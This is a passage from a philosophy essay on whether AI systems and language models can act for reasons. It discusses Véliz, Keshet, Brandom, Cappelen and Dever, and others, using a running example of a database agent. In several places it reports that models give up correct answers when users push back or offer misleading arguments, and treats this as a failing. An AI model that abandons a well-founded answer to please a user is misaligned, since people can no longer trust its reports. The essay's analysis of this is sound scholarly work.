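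Some replies accept that weapons can't act for reasons but reject the moral conclusion. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is preferable to soldiers who probably will act for the right one but might not. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that the original argument rests on an incoherent presupposition. It seems odd to object that a weapon acts without the right reasons if it can't act for any reasons. Nobody makes this objection to a landmine. Purves and colleagues see a difference, because an autonomous weapon chooses its victims. But if the weapon has no beliefs or desires, it is hard to see how it chooses in any sense that a landmine doesn't.

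### Does it take feeling?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, does try to explain why something that can't feel can't act for moral reasons. A moral zombie behaves exactly as a morally competent person would but has no feelings. Suppose it is standing on someone's foot, and she asks it to move because it is hurting her. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave, because it has never felt pain. The argument is roughly this:

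1. To act for a moral reason, an agent must value something, such as another person's freedom from pain.
2. Nothing that can't feel can value anything.
3. Algorithms can't feel.
4. So algorithms can't act for moral reasons.

Véliz adds that a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is only following an instruction. A programmer who wants a robot to avoid hurting people might instruct it not to make them cry, but the robot would then refuse to vaccinate a child. Véliz thinks adding exceptions would only produce a more complicated substitute for the moral reason.

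This is a good objection to the robot, but it doesn't depend on the robot's lack of feeling. Someone with normal feelings who refused to vaccinate children because they cry would be making the same mistake. Language models also don't work from a list of instructions and exceptions that someone has written. Véliz claims that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that we can only programme it differently. This was plausible in 2021, but *Who Flips?* found that a coherent argument can now change a model's answer, even from right to wrong. Giving up a right answer isn't a good response to an argument, but the model does so without being reprogrammed.

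Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can take a short path home and injure a bystander, or take a longer path and hurt nobody. He must notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against taking the shorter path, and choose accordingly, which includes being ready to choose differently if the reasons change. Feelings help people do all of this, but Semler argues that none of it requires them. An agent that had never felt pain would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like. It could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do.

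Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can understand the pain of a woman in labour, because they have felt other pains. So the dispute is about whether an agent needs to have felt any pain at all. Semler discusses a blind person who identifies colours with a device that measures light. She can learn that blue makes people feel calm, and it would be strange to deny that she has the concept of blue. Pain might be different, but Semler seems right that we would need an argument for treating it differently.

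Semler's reply is more persuasive on whether machines can recognise moral reasons than on whether they can care about them. Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally. Psychopaths, for example, can be highly intelligent and know what other people think is wrong, yet feel no remorse. But Semler points out that psychopaths might be moral agents who behave badly. Their case also suggests only that people need certain feelings to be morally motivated. A machine might have a different source of motivation, such as a stable tendency to prevent harm that guides its choices in new situations. Whether this would count as caring depends partly on what we mean by "caring".

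Gudmunsen also argues against requiring consciousness on the grounds that people are good at judging who is a moral agent, although they don't know which non-human creatures are conscious. This argument is weak because people were good at identifying gold long before they knew about atomic numbers, even though a substance must have the right atomic number to be gold.

If Véliz is right, the database agent can't postpone a migration out of concern for the customers whose records it might destroy. But it could still postpone the migration because the backup failed, since that reason needn't be moral. Véliz makes a stronger claim at one point, that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can feel their pull. That can't be true of reasons in general, because people like Kaitlyn pack a passport without feeling any pull. The argument also wouldn't exclude a machine that could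 feel, though Véliz thinks there isn't enough evidence that any algorithm can, and that feeling may require a biological body.

Véliz also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame. This is a serious concern, but it does not count against the claim that machines act for reasons. A bank can be liable for a clerk's mistake even when the clerk acted for clear reasons.

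### Is it just statistics?

Most language models use a network design called the transformer, and Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this is a reason to deny that they are morally responsible:

1. Only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Making commitments requires *intrinsic intentionality* and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
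3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor this capacity, and so lack free will.
5. So transformer-based systems are not morally responsible.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. It is intrinsic when it doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard, the thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake.

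Keshet's conclusion is about responsibility, but the argument for the fourth premise would also count against the view that machines act for reasons. Keshet holds that a model produces text according to learned statistical patterns, and that even a reasoning model selects among answers without "the recognition and evaluation of reasons as reasons".

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject this kind of argument, which they call the "Just an X" fallacy because it moves from the claim that a model predicts text to the claim that it *just* predicts text. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is not just that, because it is also worth a hundred dollars. A sceptic could add that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands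 them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed what the argument was supposed to prove.

A sceptic could explain only the model's outputs and say that nothing else needs explaining, but that wouldn't show that statistics and reasons exclude each other. In Anthropic's Dallas experiment, the model computed next-token probabilities throughout, and the information about the state affected its answer through that computation. Keshet's fourth premise therefore remains unproved, though this doesn't show that it is false.

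Keshet also argues that tokens get their meaning only from other tokens, so that nothing connects a model's text to the world. This claim is more plausible for a model that answers from memory than for an agent that reads its backup log every night and makes different decisions when the backups change.

Sampling neither gives a model reasons nor takes them away. Keshet is surely right that a random draw isn't a choice. But suppose a model gives "postpone" a probability of 99% after reading "backup failed" and 1% after reading "backup completed". The draw then has very little to do with why the model postpones. Engineers can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token.

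### Answering for what one says

The philosopher Robert Brandom works out a related idea of commitment in more detail than Keshet does. On his view, as *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) explains it, to assert something is to undertake a *commitment* that other people can hold you to. You have an *entitlement* to the claim if you can back it up. Brandom calls keeping track of who has which commitments and entitlements *scorekeeping*. For example, if an engineer reports that a backup failed, her colleagues can ask how she knows. If she only guessed, they will stop treating her report as a reason for anything.

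Fenoglio uses this account to argue that language models have no commitments. Applied to reasons, the argument looks like this:

1. To have a reason of one's own, one must take part in a practice in which participants hold one another to their commitments.
2. When people and language models interact, only the people do this. They judge whether the output is correct, and they answer for what they do with it.
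3. So a language model can produce sentences that people use as reasons, but it has no reasons of its own.

Fenoglio holds that making a model more capable wouldn't enable it to undertake commitments, because that depends on having a position in the practice. Similarly, two people can behave exactly like a married couple without being married. Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems could gain such a position under future institutions.

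An agent that persists from one day to the next seems the best candidate for a machine that acts for reasons. Suppose the database agent reads last month's log by mistake and reports that last night's backup failed. The next night it notices the log's date, tells the engineer that it had no grounds for the report, and reviews two later decisions that depended on the report. From then on, it checks the log's date before reporting anything.

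This agent seems to meet a standard for accountability set by *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, which allows an agent to make mistakes as long as others can get it to recognize them and it responds appropriately. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* similarly argues that useful military robots would need to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. The agent also avoids one of Keshet's objections, that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another without being able to reconcile the two. An agent with a record of its claims could at least find the conflict and withdraw one claim.

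But withdrawing a claim doesn't always show that an agent takes responsibility for what it says. Models often give way when users push back, so the engineer should also complain about a report that was correct. An agent that answers for its claims would check the log again and, if the log supports the report, stand by it rather than apologise and withdraw it. Keshet could still object that the agent's claims mean nothing to it, but that objection would no longer rest on anything the agent fails to do.

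Fenoglio's standard is harder to meet, because no behaviour would be enough. The engineers could ask the agent to justify its reports and refuse to rely on them until its record improved. But to hold a commitment on Fenoglio's account, the agent must also bear the consequences when it loses its entitlement, and it is unclear what the agent has to lose. The company, not the agent, would have to pay for any lost data. Véliz similarly argues that locking up a robot isn't a punishment if the robot doesn't value its freedom.

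It seems implausible, however, that an agent's reasons depend on whether anyone holds it to account. Suppose two companies run identical agents on equally reliable logs, but only one company ever questions its agent's reports. When a backup fails, both agents postpone the migration, and it would be odd to say that only one of them did so because of the failure. A shipwrecked sailor can likewise move his camp because the tide is rising, even though he answers to no one. A follower of Brandom could reply that the sailor learned to give and ask for reasons before the shipwreck. That may explain how he came to have reasons, but it doesn't show that every creature must acquire them that way. Brandom's account seems more convincing about what it takes to be answerable for a claim than about what it takes to act on one.

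### Too irrational to think?

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue from what a particular system does badly:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence.
2. Thinkers are by their nature rational.
3. So ChatGPT doesn't think.

If ChatGPT doesn't think, it presumably has no beliefs to act on, and so can't act for reasons.

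The first premise is about ChatGPT, a product whose underlying model OpenAI has replaced several times since 2024. The evidence from 2026 is mixed and doesn't test the premise directly. The models in *Who Flips?* gave way to misleading arguments, and those that Hase and Potts tested made poor use of hints from reliably wrong sources. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found highly capable models fairly coherent, and even the older DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself on the question about Python. The premise is still true if it means that models sometimes respond incorrectly to evidence, but the claim that they generally do needs much more support than these failures provide.

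People also respond badly to evidence, so the two premises have to use a standard of rationality that people meet and models don't. Cappelen and Dever warn against the Performance–Existence Fallacy, their name for treating poor performance as evidence that a capacity is missing. Young children make up answers and refuse to defend them, but nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens who conclude that humans have no minds because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

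Stoljar and Zhang don't simply commit this fallacy, because their second premise is supposed to connect rationality with thinking. But the words "by their nature" may allow for exceptions. Dogs are by nature four-legged, but a dog that has lost a leg is still a dog. A defender could reply that a person who reasons badly has a capacity to respond to evidence but fails to use it, whereas ChatGPT never had the capacity. That would be an important difference, but we would need experiments, not this argument, to find out whether ChatGPT has the capacity. The reply also wouldn't apply to a later system that responded to evidence as well as people do.

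### Turning the arguments round

Cappelen and Dever describe a pattern in many sceptical arguments, which they call a "game of lack". The sceptic names something that thinking requires, claims that language models lack it, and concludes that they don't think. Cappelen and Dever discuss eight such claims. One is that ChatGPT can't feel pleasure or displeasure, which is close to Véliz's argument, and another is that it has only derived intentionality, which is Keshet's argument. We can answer such an argument by denying either that thinking requires the thing named or that language models lack it.

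We can also reverse the argument. If ChatGPT thinks, and thinking requires intrinsic intentionality, then ChatGPT has intrinsic intentionality. Cappelen and Dever start from simple observations about ChatGPT's abilities, such as that it understands our question when we ask for the capital of France. They combine these observations with assumptions about how mental capacities depend on one another, and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. If they are right, it presumably has what the first version of Purves and colleagues' argument requires.

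Reversing a sceptic's argument works only if we are more confident that the model thinks than the sceptic is that it lacks something essential. This may be reasonable for intrinsic intentionality, since it is unclear how anyone would detect its absence. It is much less reasonable for pleasure, because few people would conclude from a chatbot's answers to geography questions that it can enjoy things. Cappelen and Dever accuse sceptics of assuming the answer, but their own argument has a similar problem. Sceptics won't accept its first observation, because they dispute whether ChatGPT understands the question.

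We also probably can't infer a whole set of capacities from a few, since capacities that occur together in people, such as planning and initiative, can occur separately in language models. Even a complete agent can have a good ground for an action and not act on it, as Jones does when he ignores the rota. So we couldn't infer the reason for any particular thing ChatGPT does from the conclusion that it is an agent.

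### Weak reasons-responsiveness

*Against Coercion* makes a more modest claim, that current models are *reasons-responsive* in a weak sense defined by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in 1998. Suppose an agent does something as a result of a certain internal process. The process is weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least one possible situation,

- there is a sufficient reason for the agent to do something else,
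- the agent recognises this reason, and
- the agent does the other thing because of it.

The agent doesn't have to respond to every good reason, or even most of them. *Against Coercion* argues that language models show some responsiveness of this kind when they balance instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. A model commenting on a mediocre novel can't apply a fixed rule, because full honesty may be unhelpful and too much kindness may be dishonest. It has to work out what matters most in that conversation.

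This is a reasonable claim, but weak responsiveness is too easily achieved to show that an agent acts for a particular reason. A gambler who would leave the casino only if it caught fire is weakly reasons-responsive, but we learn almost nothing from that about why she is still playing. Jones is weakly reasons-responsive too, because he would keep his daughter off the field if she broke her leg, but her turn is still not his reason for sending her on. The database agent might go ahead if it learned that the database was only a test copy, and yet be waiting tonight because of an instruction unrelated to the backup. Fischer and Ravizza themselves require more than weak responsiveness for moral responsibility, including a regular and understandable pattern in the reasons that an agent recognises.

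The definition also depends on what it means to recognise a reason. A thermostat turns off the heating when a room gets too warm, and there is usually sufficient reason to do so. If that counts as recognising a reason, a thermostat is weakly reasons-responsive. If recognising a reason means taking something to favour an action, this returns us to the second version of Purves and colleagues' argument. Butterfill suggests that a creature that merely uses information cares only about the outcome, whereas an agent that acts for reasons can also care whether what it is doing is reasonable. A coding agent that reviews its own plan, finds that a step doesn't follow and changes it has at least some of this second ability.

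An agent with a general ability to recognise reasons and respond to them could act for a reason. To act for a particular reason, it must use that ability on that occasion. The database agent waits tonight *because the backup failed* only if it is using that ability to respond to the failure.
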